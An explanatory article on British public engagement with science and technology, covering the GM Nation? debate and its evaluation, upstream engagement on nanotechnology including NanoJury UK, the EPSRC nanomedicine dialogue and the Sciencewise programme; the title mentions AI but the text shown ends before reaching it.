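# Early public engagement with technology: what GM Nation? and nanotechnology taught, and how the lessons are applied to AI

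## What was the GM Nation? debate, and what did its evaluators find?

Public engagement with science is any organised way of involving people who are neither experts nor officials in decisions about science and technology. Upstream engagement happens early, while the aims and direction of research can still change, or, as *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) puts it, "in advance of significant applications or controversy". The British government sponsored GM Nation?, a debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, in 2003, when farmers in North America, Argentina and China already grew the crops, so it was not upstream. Advocates of upstream engagement were reacting against this experience. The think tank Demos judged in its 2004 pamphlet *See-through Science* that the debate had come too late.

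### Background

The debate followed a decade of trouble over food. Ministers had assured the public that British beef was safe, but in 1996 they announced a probable link between bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") and a fatal brain disease in humans. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) treats BSE as the turning point in how people viewed British science policy. GM food arrived in the shops at about the same time. The American company Monsanto shipped unlabelled GM soya to Europe, retailers took a GM tomato paste off their shelves, and in 1998–9 scientists quarrelled in public over whether GM potatoes were safe to eat. In 1998 the government began the farm-scale evaluations, field trials that compared how growing certain GM and conventional crops affected wildlife. Campaigners tried to destroy the trial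 crops, and police made arrests.

In such disputes, officials had tended to assume that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it, and that information will win them over. Scholars call this the deficit model. After BSE, it was hard to defend. In 2000 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee diagnosed a "crisis of trust" and recommended more openness, and other official reports of the period urged scientists and policymakers to hold a dialogue with interested parties. Rowe and colleagues note that the official diagnosis shifted from a lack of public knowledge to a lack of public trust. This was a real change, but it still allows a government to see the public's attitude as the problem to fix.

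GM Nation? began with the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), a new advisory body whose members came from several sides of the GM argument. Its 2001 report, *Crops on Trial*, said that policy should "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view" and called for a wide public debate before any decision to grow the trial crops commercially. Margaret Beckett, the responsible minister, agreed in July 2002. She set up the public debate, a review of the science and a study of the economics, to run in parallel. Ministers told Parliament that an independent Steering Board would run the debate under Malcolm Grant, who also chaired the AEBC, and that the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, David King, would lead the science review (Hansard). The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit took on the economics.

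### How the debate worked

The Steering Board started with framing, or deciding which questions the debate would be about. In November 2002 its contractors held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, each lasting about three hours. Eight were for members of the public with no active involvement in the GM issue, and the ninth was for people who were already involved. The Board wanted to hear how ordinary people made sense of the subject before it wrote any materials, and the questions on its later feedback form drew on the workshops.

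The main debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003, and had three parts:

- **Open meetings.** Anyone could attend. Six large "Tier 1" meetings, run by professional facilitators, drew about 1,000 people in all. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 "Tier 2" meetings, and voluntary groups held an estimated 600 or more "Tier 3" meetings of very variable formality. The total attendance was perhaps 20,000.
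- **A website and a feedback form.** The site had over 24,000 unique visitors. The form, on paper and online, had 13 statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions, and some 36,500 people completed it.
- **Ten closed groups.** The contractors recruited 77 people to reflect a broad cross-section of the population. These "narrow-but-deep" groups met twice, two weeks apart, and in between their members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries. The Board conceived of them as a "control" on the open meetings.

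Tier 1 meetings had a fairly loose structure. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) describes how people arrived to a video playing in the background and found booklets of arguments for and against on their seats, with no time set aside to read them. They split into small groups, elected a moderator in each, talked about whatever they liked, and then listened to each moderator report back.

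The debate was short of money throughout. The budget began at £250,000, and early in 2003 the environment department offered another £200,000, according to *UK GM debate to include crop trials* (2003), a news report on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops. *The GM Nation? debate*, an Open University teaching text, gives the final figure as £500,000. The budget did not cover an evaluation, so Rowe and colleagues, who had been following the AEBC's work, became the official evaluators without payment from the Board.

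The timetable caused more damage. Beckett's terms of reference had promised the public comprehensive, evidence-based information on the science and the economics, but the science panel reported only in July 2003, the month the debate closed. It judged the risk to human health from existing GM crops very low, and said that nobody had enough information to predict how the herbicides used with some of them would affect wildlife in the long term. The first results from the farm-scale trials came out in October, after the Steering Board had published its findings on 24 September. Early in 2003 the organisers had expected the trial results by mid-July and proposed a schedule that would include them in the debate. Instead, 20,000 people discussed the crops without the trial evidence the government was waiting for.

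### The self-selection problem

The headline finding was that 54% of respondents to the feedback form did not want GM crops grown in the United Kingdom under any circumstances. Another 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. These figures, from the extract of the Steering Board's report in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), are based on a random sample of 2,045 written answers. The figures for the 13 agree-or-disagree statements are based on all 36,557 forms. The BBC headlined its story "Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'", although the first sentence referred only to Britons who had taken part.

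The people who took part had chosen to do so, and the evaluators commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI to find out how much this mattered. MORI interviewed 1,363 people, chosen to match the population of Great Britain, in their homes between 19 July and 12 September 2003. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it.

The 36% and the 54% come from different questions, one about GM food in general and the other about whether GM crops should ever be grown in Britain, so the gap between them can't simply be read as bias. The evaluators had anticipated this problem and had MORI repeat the attitude statements from the debate's own form in its survey. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) could therefore compare equivalent answers. Two of the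 statements suggest that the debate's forms reflected the public's worries fairly accurately but greatly understated its hopes. Among the debate's respondents, 93% agreed that too little is known about the long-term health effects of GM food, against 85% in the survey. Only 13% of the debate's respondents agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries, against 56% in the survey.

The 36,557 feedback forms can be further from public opinion than MORI's survey of 1,363 people because a larger sample reduces only random sampling error. For a purely random sample of 36,557 people, the usual 95% margin of error is about half a percentage point either way; for 1,363 people it is about 2.7 points (MORI's quota sample only approximates a random one). By this measure, the feedback form was five times as precise. But the margin doesn't include the error that arises when people with one opinion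 are more likely to respond than people with another. Suppose that 56% of people think GM crops could help developing countries, and that the other 44% are eight and a half times as likely to fill in a form. There would then be 374 forms from the second group for every 56 from the first, so only 13% of respondents would think GM crops could help. Collecting ten times as many forms in the same way would narrow the margin of error but still give 13%.

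The ratio in this example is illustrative, and some of the real gap may come from people who changed their minds during the debate. Such changes probably do not explain most of the gap, since 74% of respondents said their views had stayed the same.

Weighting the answers to match the population by sex and age would not have corrected the figures either. Women and people aged 35 to 54 were over-represented, but they were only slightly more hostile to GM than average. In each group 58% wanted no GM crops ever, against 54% overall, so weighting would have moved the total by a point or two. The distortion came from the opinions of the people who chose to respond, and it did not require an organised campaign. The Board checked 200 of the written answers for signs of a campaign and found only three respondents who had copied out the same list of questions.

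The survey supported the debate's findings on several points. Opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one, 79% wanted bodies separate from government to regulate it, and only 19% felt confident that the British government regulated it adequately. The Board's "key messages" that people were uneasy, mistrusted government and saw little case for early commercial growing were therefore not just a result of who took part. But the open debate missed the large number of people in the middle. Pidgeon and colleagues concluded that British opinion was "not a unitary whole", and that it included much ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

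MORI's figures over time also do not fit well with the Board's message that attitudes harden as people engage with the subject. Opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate, while the share with no view either way rose from 25% to 39%. Some of this change may come from the design of the last survey, which asked about GM food in the middle of a long questionnaire on risk.

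### What the Board made of the closed groups

That message depended on the 77 people in the closed groups. The Board had expected critics to say that the open meetings attracted activists, and it used the groups to look for a "silent majority" with different views.

Most members of the groups had no fixed position, and they voiced more doubt than people at the open meetings. They did not want early commercial growing, but they preferred delaying it to abandoning it, and they were more willing to see possible benefits, such as cheaper medicines. Over the two weeks they became more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks, especially long-term effects on health. The Board concluded that attitudes to GM in the general population harden as people learn more, and that the public was not completely different from an activist minority.

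If the finding about learning is right, it is a problem for the deficit model, which predicts that information will reassure people. The feedback forms alone could not settle whether it is right. They showed that the people least involved in the debate were the least hostile, but that would be true whether involvement makes people hostile or hostility makes people get involved. The closed groups are valuable because only they followed the same people over time.

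The groups are much weaker evidence of how representative the open meetings were. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed the Board's use of them for this purpose in a letter to *Nature*. According to the Open University, the organisers then played down the claim about representativeness and stressed the change in views over the two weeks. That was sensible, because a random sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. But without a similar group that didn't take part in the exercise, nobody can say how far the members were responding to the evidence and how far to a summer of news coverage about GM.

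### The evaluators' verdict

The evaluators judged the debate against three standards, one from the sponsors, one from the participants and one from the academic literature.

The evaluators found the sponsors' standard nearly unusable. The Steering Board produced a list of objectives only after prompting, and the evaluators received it after the first workshop. They considered most of the objectives unclear, impossible to measure (for instance, that the debate should be "innovative") or trivial (that the Board should deliver a report). To find the participants' standard, they asked people at the Tier 1 meetings what had been good and bad about the event and inferred from the answers what those people valued. Many cared whether they had learned something, which neither of the other standards covered.

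The evaluators took nine criteria from the literature. Gene Rowe, one of the evaluators, had published them with Lynn Frewer in 2000, having gathered them from earlier writing on what makes public participation successful. The table lists them alongside the answers that 620 people gave on leaving the Tier 1 meetings, as Rowe and colleagues reported them.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Answers from the Tier 1 meetings |
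|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Participants resemble the affected public | 34% thought those present a fair cross-section; 57% did not |
| Independence | Organisers run the process without bias | 61% thought the organisers were not pushing a view; 18% disagreed |
| Early involvement | The public comes in as soon as value judgments matter | 80% thought the event too late to influence policy; 11% disagreed |
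| Influence | The results have a genuine effect on policy | 16% expected the government to take the feedback seriously; 72% did not |
| Transparency | The public can see how decisions come about | 23% thought there was no hidden agenda; 56% disagreed |
| Resources | Participants have the information and time they need | 34% had all the information they wanted; 51% did not |
| Task definition | Participants know what their task is | 71% were clear about it; 20% were not |
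| Structured dialogue (originally "structured decision making") | The event has a suitable structure for discussion | 78% felt able to have their say; 15% did not |
| Cost-effectiveness | The exercise is worth its cost | The evaluators left this out |

People who attended the meetings thought they were run fairly but doubted that they would make any difference. They were more educated than the public as a whole, as about two-thirds had a degree, compared with a fifth of the adult population. They were also so suspicious of GM policy that they might have expected to be ignored whatever the government intended. The evaluators therefore observed meetings, interviewed Board members and followed the press as well as using questionnaires. They saw only two of the ten closed groups and a small sample of the local meetings, many of which the organisers did not know about.

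The evaluators found that participants were unrepresentative of the wider public and more hostile to GM food. Some participants complained that they could not have a proper debate with so few GM supporters in the room. In their 2004 report, the evaluators concluded that outright opposition in the country was probably lower than the debate's findings indicated.

Another major criticism was that the debate lacked clear aims, a problem that went beyond the Board's list of objectives. Michael Meacher, then environment minister, told Parliament in March 2003 that the government would judge the debate by the opportunities it gave people to understand the issues and reach their own judgement (Hansard, 2003). But the Board's indicators of success included an impact on government. People attending a meeting in Taunton or Swansea could not have known whether its purpose was to inform them or ministers.

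The debate lacked resources, especially time. The Board had to deliver its report ten weeks after the debate ended, and the evaluators called the result an "over-hasty, under-resourced and methodologically worrying analysis". They judged the debate's influence to be minor. Even so, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues credited the exercise as an innovative and unprecedented experiment for Britain. The public also seems to have liked the principle, as about three-quarters of respondents in the MORI survey thought debates of this kind would be useful for other new technologies.

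Members of Parliament largely agreed about the process but were blunter about who was at fault. In November 2003 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) called the exercise "an opportunity missed". The committee found that the science review, the economic study and the trial results had all come too late to inform the debate, and that the process had reached only a self-selecting group whose views were already formed. It blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline". The government disputed the complaint about money. Elliot Morley, by then the environment minister, had already promised a full written response to the debate and told the Commons in October that it might influence which studies the government commissioned, on health effects for example, according to Hansard (2003).

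### The decision on the crops

In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize for commercial growing and refused GM beet and oilseed rape, according to a BBC report in GMWatch's *Public opposition to GM crops has hardened during the past two years* (2004). The reasons are clearest in the farm-scale results, which UK Parliament's briefing *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) set out two months before the decision. GM beet and spring oilseed rape had been worse for many groups of wildlife than the conventional crops, because the herbicides used with them killed more of the weeds that insects and birds depend on. GM maize had been better for wildlife than conventional maize.

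The government's decision matched the trial results for each crop. The refusals of beet and rape do not show whether ministers listened to the trials or to the public, since both favoured refusal. Maize is more informative because the trials favoured it, while the Steering Board had reported little support for early commercial growing of any GM crop. The government approved the maize, which suggests that it gave the trials more weight than the debate, though public unease may still have affected the conditions or pace of approval. Rowe and colleagues, who had better access than anyone else outside government, also concluded that ministers had set policy according to other concerns, "with no clear input from the debate results".

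## What is upstream engagement, and what happened when it was tried on nanotechnology?

*See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004) concluded from GM Nation? that the public can influence a technology only if governments involve people before companies, ministers and researchers commit themselves to it. James Wilsdon, of Demos, and Rebecca Willis, of the environmental organisation Green Alliance, called for this earlier, "upstream" engagement, and nanotechnology became the test case.

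Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the atomic scale. Below about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), a material's chemical and electrical properties can change. These changes make such materials useful, but they may also make a substance that is safe in bulk unsafe as very small particles. In 2004 most of the promised applications were still predictions. Wilsdon and Willis thought the field was roughly where biotechnology had been around 1980, when its uses were not yet settled.

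### The argument of *See-through Science*

The pamphlet starts from the observation that officials and scientists treat almost any dispute about a new technology as a dispute about risk. Researchers at Lancaster University had compared public attitudes to GM and to information technology, and found that policymakers tended to ask only what the risks were. Members of the public also wanted to know what effects nobody had anticipated, who would deal with them, and whether those people could be trusted. A risk assessment can't answer these questions, because it covers only hazards that somebody already knows how to look for.

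A debate about risk also leaves out who owns a technology, who benefits from it and what it is for. Wilsdon and Willis argued that policymakers behave as if everyone had already discussed and agreed on its purpose. Their example was a US National Science Foundation report that listed "brain-to-brain interaction" among the possible benefits of combining nanotechnology with other fields. They asked who had decided on this goal, and whether it was a good use of research money when more than a billion people lacked safe water.

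Such questions surface eventually, as they did over GM crops. But by then companies have invested and governments have made plans, so people can oppose the technology but can do little to redirect it. Wilsdon and Willis concluded that the public should be involved while funders and researchers are still choosing their priorities, and should help set the questions as well as answer them. Elected politicians would still make the final decisions.

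Early public debate had been tried before. In 1994 the Science Museum and a research council held a three-day conference on plant biotechnology, where a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts. Wilsdon and Willis objected that earlier exercises of this kind had relied on experts, mostly discussed risk and usually had no link to anyone's decisions. They quoted a commentator who said the 1994 conference took place "in a political cul-de-sac".

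They also thought that organisers should be clear about why they were engaging the public at all, and distinguished three reasons:

- **Normative:** people in a democracy ought to have a say.
- **Instrumental:** engagement serves the organiser's interests, for instance by building trust.
- **Substantive:** engagement improves the decision itself.

A company might ask a group of citizens about a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles. Its reason is instrumental if it uses their answers to write a more reassuring label, and substantive if their answers could lead it to change or drop the product.

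Wilsdon and Willis judged the motives for GM Nation? to be partly normative, because ministers had followed their advisers' recommendation, and "definitely instrumental", because ministers wanted to be seen to do the right thing. They doubted there was a substantive motive, because the government had never explained how it would use the results. They inferred this from what the government didn't say, but it fits the evaluators' finding that the debate had no clear input into policy.

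The pamphlet took another distinction from Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, between opening a debate up and closing it down. Opening up brings out hidden assumptions and alternatives, while closing down narrows the discussion until it yields an answer that officials can act on. The same method can do either. A citizens' jury closes the debate down if it may only consider whether a product is safe, but can open it up if it may also ask whether anybody needs the product. Holding a debate early is therefore not enough, because an early debate can be as narrow as a late one.

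### How the idea entered policy

Official documents were already using the language of upstream debate when the pamphlet appeared. Wilsdon and Willis had presented an early version of their case in a 2003 conference paper, and that summer the government asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The academies put an environmentalist, a social scientist and a consumer advocate on their working group alongside the scientists and engineers. They also commissioned a survey and two workshops with members of the public.

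Their report came out on 29 July 2004. According to *Moving engagement "upstream"?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007), the report called nanotechnology upstream because many of the important funding decisions lay ahead, the more radical effects were hypothetical, and the subject had no real place in public discussion. Nick Pidgeon had sat on the working group. The report made 21 recommendations, including a properly funded public dialogue.

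Wilsdon and Willis welcomed the report but thought it still gave priority to risk. It acknowledged that people would ask who controlled nanotechnology and who benefited, but did little to answer those questions beyond calling for more research. They also complained that the academies had treated the public as an ingredient in the recipe, when the public should have helped to write it.

In its ten-year framework for science and innovation, also from 2004, the government promised to hold debates upstream so that poor dialogue would not leave technologies "held back by public scepticism". The motive was instrumental. An early debate that persuaded people a technology was unnecessary would have failed by the framework's standard, though it could have succeeded by the pamphlet's. Wilsdon and Willis pointed out that the framework also set up a board to steer up to £178 million of public money for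 technology, and that the board was made up mainly of senior business leaders, with little or no room for the public.

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon found the same division when they interviewed 24 people with a stake in nanotechnology, including scientists, campaigners and officials, in the months after the academies reported. Some wanted the public to influence research, while others hoped to give people the facts before alarming stories took hold. The two researchers warned that a "deficit" of engagement could replace the old deficit of knowledge. Officials would then blame opposition on too little dialogue, and still would not consider that the opponents might have a point.

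### NanoJury UK

The best-known trial of upstream engagement began outside government. Doug Parr of Greenpeace and Mark Welland, who led nanoscience research at Cambridge, proposed a citizens' jury. PEALS, a Newcastle University centre specialising in public participation, ran it, and the *Guardian* was the media partner. Greenpeace, PEALS, the Cambridge nanotechnology collaboration and a European research network called FRONTIERS paid for it. *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) puts the cash cost at £45,000 up to June 2005, on top of a good deal of unpaid staff time. Willis, one of the main advocates of upstream engagement, chaired the panel that oversaw the jury.

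The jurors came from Calderdale in West Yorkshire. PEALS found them by writing to people on the electoral register and by asking youth and community workers for suggestions. Gavelin and colleagues count 16 jurors, but Singh, who worked on the project, counts 25 in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*.

The jurors chose their first topic, which was young people, exclusion and crime in their area, and spent eight evenings on it. The organisers had chosen the second, nanotechnology, and the jurors spent ten sessions of two and a half hours on it. They heard six witnesses, whom the oversight panel selected. Each witness spoke for up to 15 minutes, left the room while the jurors worked out their questions with a facilitator, then came back to answer them. One witness, from the campaigning ETC Group, argued for a moratorium. Another described what new technologies had done to rural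 communities in Uganda.

The jurors wrote twenty recommendations. NanoJury UK's *Our provisional recommendations* gives levels of support instead of vote counts. Ten recommendations had the jury's support, though some jurors were uncertain about four of them. The other ten had "weak support", meaning only a minority was in favour.

The jury supported testing all manufactured nanoparticles as if they were new substances and labelling them in plain English. It wanted public research money to go to long-term problems such as health and the environment, with more openness about where it was spent. It also wanted the government to back nanotechnologies that would bring jobs to Britain. It called for further public juries at key stages of any new technology, grants for solar power, and access to safe and effective nano-medicines on the National Health Service without discrimination, though some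 jurors were uncertain about these last three proposals.

The minority proposals were more mixed. One was to reduce ethical controls and red tape, and another was to let poor people decide the prices of new technologies. After hearing the evidence from Uganda, some jurors wanted companies to ration phone use so that customers would not fall into debt. The jury had to add notes explaining how several of these related to nanotechnology. None of the twenty included a moratorium.

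Four jurors presented the results in London on 21 September 2005. Harper reports in *The Verdict* that all four said yes when a journalist asked whether nanotechnology was a good thing on the whole. Richard Jones, a physicist who took part in the project, wrote in the Soft Machines blog post *Nanojury UK* that their approval depended on somebody making sure the technology was safe.

Among the sponsors, Welland was satisfied with the integrity of the process, but Parr told the meeting that the recommendations did not reflect the richness of the discussions, and noted that nobody had mentioned a moratorium. He later conceded in *NanoJury UK* that the recommendations looked "relatively anodyne and inconsistent", but argued that they challenged the way science policy worked. His best example is the request for openness about spending. By his account, nobody on the oversight panel could give an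 overview of what Britain was spending on nanotechnology and why, though all of them knew the field to some extent.

Adrian Butt, who chaired the group that coordinated nanotechnology policy across government departments, promised to discuss the recommendations with the group and report back. Jones thought he seemed pleased with them and took them as close to an endorsement of existing policy. But Butt also warned that such exercises would not determine policy by themselves, only provide "social intelligence" for policymakers. Jurors asked when the government would hold further juries, but it could not give a date. NanoJury UK (2005) reports that working groups at the event concluded that no part of government considered itself responsible for the jury's broader concerns, such as the direction of research spending. Singh later reported that the trade and industry department had promised a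 response "in the short term" but had neither provided one nor explained why.

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, who observed the jury, called it a "successful first step". They thought its balanced recommendations should reassure scientists and businesses that public engagement would not bring out only fears. Jones reports that Pidgeon also praised the mix of jurors, the strong oversight panel and the direct link to government, though that link looks less impressive given the missing response.

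Singh objected, in issue 58 of the journal *Participatory Learning and Action*, that the subject was remote from the jurors' lives. "It doesn't matter how far you move upstream if the stream is polluted", Singh wrote. The jurors had helped to find the witnesses for their own topic, who included youth workers, drug rehabilitation workers and police officers. The organisers picked the witnesses on nanotechnology, which limited what the jurors could discuss. The scientists and policymakers came for the nanotechnology and missed what local people knew about crime and education.

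Both assessments can be right. The jury showed that people with no background in nanotechnology could question specialists and reach sensible conclusions in 25 hours. But *See-through Science* had asked for the public to help set the questions, and when these jurors were free to choose a question, they chose one about their own town. This was one group in one place, and their choice doesn't show that they didn't care about technology. Singh's claim that some of them wanted technological progress to serve community development rests on the organisers' impressions. Still, if organisers choose nanotechnology as a jury's topic, they can't find out whether the jurors would have chosen it themselves.

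### What the other projects found

In 2005 the government published a programme of public engagement on nanotechnology, which listed projects it was funding and others it considered relevant. It funded the Nanodialogues, a set of experiments by Demos. Demos also ran *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology*, in which members of the public considered whether to use nanoparticles to clean up pollution. The participants recognised that nobody yet knew for certain what would happen to nanoscale iron released into the environment, and called for more research.

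Another project, Small Talk, helped science festivals and similar bodies hold discussions. It supported 20 events with more than 1,200 participants in all, although most of the early events were lectures or panel debates with questions at the end.

The government also helped fund the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, which the participation charity Involve set up to learn from six British projects, including these and NanoJury UK. In the group's 2007 final report, Gavelin and colleagues found that upstream engagement could produce useful messages about people's hopes and fears, expose research funding to public scrutiny, and give scientists and officials time to think about the wider implications of their work. Participants gained knowledge and confidence, and some of the scientists lost their preconceptions about the public.

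They were less positive about what happened afterwards, because institutions lacked the capacity, and often the interest, to use the results, and few people outside the events benefited. The report recommended that organisers and funders agree on a purpose at the start, and that institutions reply formally and within a reasonable time, explaining what they would and would not act on. Evaluators had already criticised GM Nation? for lacking an agreed purpose, and NanoJury UK was still waiting for a formal reply.

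The group, chaired by Jones, included Wilsdon, Pidgeon, Singh and organisers of several of the projects under review, so its praise for the projects deserves some caution. Its criticisms are more convincing because the members had little reason to exaggerate them.

### Objections to upstream engagement

Joyce Tait, who studies the governance of the life sciences, argued in *The governance of science* (2010) that social scientists had committed themselves to public engagement without asking how it would affect the use of evidence. Tait drew on the experience of GM crops, where activists had destroyed trials and refused to consider other views, the media had reported their claims fairly uncritically, and many European governments had kept the crops out despite finding no evidence of harm from approved varieties. If public engagement could steer research without anyone weighing the evidence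 on risks and benefits, Tait expected decisions to change with each shift in opinion and each media campaign. Tait called for "rules for engagement" that set standards for evidence, and for more care about when one group's values should restrict other people's choices.

Some evidence supports the worry about shifting opinion. In MORI's surveys, opposition to GM food fell sharply over a few months in 2003, whereas a research programme lasts for years.

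Wilsdon had already answered a cruder version of the objection in openDemocracy's *Small talk* (2005). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Taverne had said that nobody decides by referendum whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Wilsdon replied that upstream engagement meant getting scientists to reflect on the social side of their work, not holding votes on laboratory work or putting lay members on every funding committee. Stirling argued in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that critics, and even some supporters, often misunderstand the reasons for engagement.

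A better reply to Tait is that evidence about risk can't settle the choices that upstream engagement is supposed to inform. Toxicology can show whether a particle harms lungs, but not whether public money should go to solar cells or cosmetics, and there may be no product to test when a funder makes that choice. Without public involvement, officials, scientists and companies will decide according to their own values. The nanotechnology jurors didn't ignore evidence either, since one of their main requests was for more safety testing. But Tait's last point still holds. A jury of 16 people has no mandate to restrict anyone else's choices, which is a good reason to treat its conclusions as advice.

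Supporters of early debate face a more awkward difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what effects it will have. By the time they do, investment and habit have made it hard to change. *Open Engagement* notes that the dilemma originally concerned large engineering technologies and has become increasingly relevant to the life sciences.

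GM Nation? suffered from the second half of the dilemma and NanoJury UK from the first. One juror said some of the work was "so far ahead that even the scientists aren't sure where it is going", and Pidgeon identified the same problem. This uncertainty may explain why the jurors turned to mobile phones and wind turbines, which they could picture.

Advocates can partly answer this, because people can discuss what a technology is for before they know its effects. A wide range of participants may also spot early which versions would be hardest to control later, such as those that are very large or slow to build. But people easily agree on general purposes such as better health and more jobs, and they face hard choices only once specific proposals compete for money. The jurors proposed repeating the exercise at key stages of development. That seems right, and it also answers Wilsdon's complaint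 that some institutions treated engagement as a "prophylactic", to swallow early and then forget. It would cost more, though, and institutions would have to keep listening after the first event.

### Why nanotechnology did not become "the next GM"

Policymakers and scientists embraced upstream engagement partly because they were desperate to stop nanotechnology from becoming "the next GM". No comparable public outcry followed in Britain. The dialogues are unlikely to be the reason, because they involved so few people. Small Talk's 1,200 participants were about one in 50,000 of the population, and GM Nation? had drawn many more people without calming the controversy. The press did not spread the message either. Jones found only one article on the jury's verdict in the national papers, a "perfunctory" one in the *Guardian*, which was a sponsor.

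The academies' survey found very low public awareness of nanotechnology in 2004, and people don't protest against something they have never heard of. The dialogues were too small to raise that awareness. Low awareness is therefore a simpler explanation for the lack of protest than successful engagement, at least for those years.

The two technologies also reached the public in different ways, and perhaps nanotechnology was never likely to become the next GM. People encountered GM in their food, around the time of the BSE crisis, and a single company, Monsanto, came to represent it. "Nanotechnology" covers many materials and techniques, with no one product or firm to boycott, and the uses that most excited the jurors were medicine and renewable energy. The public was not hostile to science in general. Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement* cites a poll, quoted in a 2005 Demos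 pamphlet, in which 86% of people thought science made a good contribution to society.

Engagement may have had an effect through organisations rather than the general public. Several of the people Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed had expected the academies' inquiry to bury the issue, but changed their minds when they saw who was on the working group. Greenpeace, which had fought GM crops, helped to run a jury. These examples suggest better relations among the people most likely to start or join a public dispute. But the inquiry also drew in the National Consumer Council, which had not looked at nanotechnology before, and informing a campaigning body can create an opponent as easily as an ally. Nobody can say which effect was larger without a similar country that held no dialogues for comparison.

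The government's framework implied an instrumental test, judging engagement by whether the public stayed calm. The substantive test is whether funders chose different research because of what the public told them. NanoJury UK was unlikely to pass this test because no funder had committed to act on its verdict. A research council's later dialogue on nanotechnology for healthcare had a better chance because the council was about to decide what to fund.

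## Has public dialogue changed science policy in Britain?

Public dialogue has changed specific decisions in Britain, but there is little evidence that it has changed how the government thinks about science. In a public dialogue, recruited members of the public learn about a subject, discuss it with specialists and report their views to a decision-maker. Public dialogue became the government's main way of involving people in decisions about new technology after GM Nation?, which had little influence on policy.

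A public dialogue may influence policy in several ways, or it may have no visible effect. It may change a decision, so that a funder drops a project it would otherwise have supported. It may change the framing, so that officials ask who needs a technology as well as whether it is safe. It may also teach people inside an institution something they later use in other work. Supporters of dialogue often point to changed decisions when critics are looking for changed framing.

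### The 2008 dialogue on nanotechnology for healthcare

The clearest example of public dialogue changing a decision comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which led public funding of nanotechnology. Richard Jones, a physicist who had worked on NanoJury UK, advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee. He describes the dialogue in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*.

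The council had £15 million for research on nanotechnology in medicine and wanted to concentrate it on one or two areas. It consulted academics, clinicians and companies, and identified six candidates. In spring 2008 the research company BMRB put these to members of the public in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. A demographically balanced group of 22 people met twice in each city, about 88 people in all. Scientists and social scientists joined the discussions. Council staff also attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

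Jones's *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Soft Machines, 2008) reports that the participants saw good and bad in all six areas but had clear preferences. They put prevention and early diagnosis first, because early information would let people change how they lived. Better-targeted drugs for serious diseases came second. They gave lower priority to surfaces that kill microbes, materials that help to regenerate tissue, and the development of new drugs. They had the most doubts about "theranostics", devices that would diagnose a condition and release the treatment automatically, because they thought patients would lose control. However, they explicitly rejected an approach so cautious that the field would stagnate.

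About a dozen experts on an advisory team then recommended the two areas that the public had ranked highest, and the council's call for proposals left theranostics out. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, attributed the omission "to a large extent" to public objections. The headline was too strong, since the council had not halted any existing research. Jones told Corbyn that academics, industry and doctors had also been consulted, but that the public had given the council "something to think about which was not obvious".

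The match between the public's ranking and the funding call doesn't prove that the dialogue influenced the call, because the experts might have picked the same two areas anyway. The omission of theranostics is better evidence. Jones recalled that scientists were "really excited" by the idea, so it would have had a good chance of funding without the dialogue. He was close to the exercise and had some reason to see it as a success, but he played down the public's role when a journalist offered him a more dramatic story.

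The dialogue did not change the framing. Participants could rank six kinds of nanomedicine, but they could not send the £15 million elsewhere. Wilsdon and Willis had wanted the public to help set the questions, but here experts set them. Still, the fixed list of options was one reason the dialogue worked. Jones thought it produced a more focused discussion than earlier exercises, whose recommendations could seem generic. A narrow question tied to a pending decision makes public influence more likely and easier to detect, but it gives the public no say on the larger questions.

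Jack Stilgoe, then at Demos, told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the research projects looked. Jones knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined research funding. The exercise had been slow and expensive, so he did not expect the council to repeat it for every decision.

### How Sciencewise works

The government's Sciencewise programme, founded in 2004, was meant to make dialogue a routine part of policymaking. The science department now funds it through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. A government department, regulator or research council commissions each dialogue. The programme's director, Weeks (2026), writes in the blog post *Sciencewise* that the programme offers up to 50% matched funding and a specialist adviser.

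The 2018 edition of Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology* sets out how a dialogue should run. The commissioner needs a "policy hook", meaning a decision that the results can still affect, and must be willing to change its mind. The dialogue should start with a broad question where possible, for example by asking how the country should meet its energy needs before asking whether to build nuclear power stations. People with a stake in the subject help to oversee the process and check the information given to participants.

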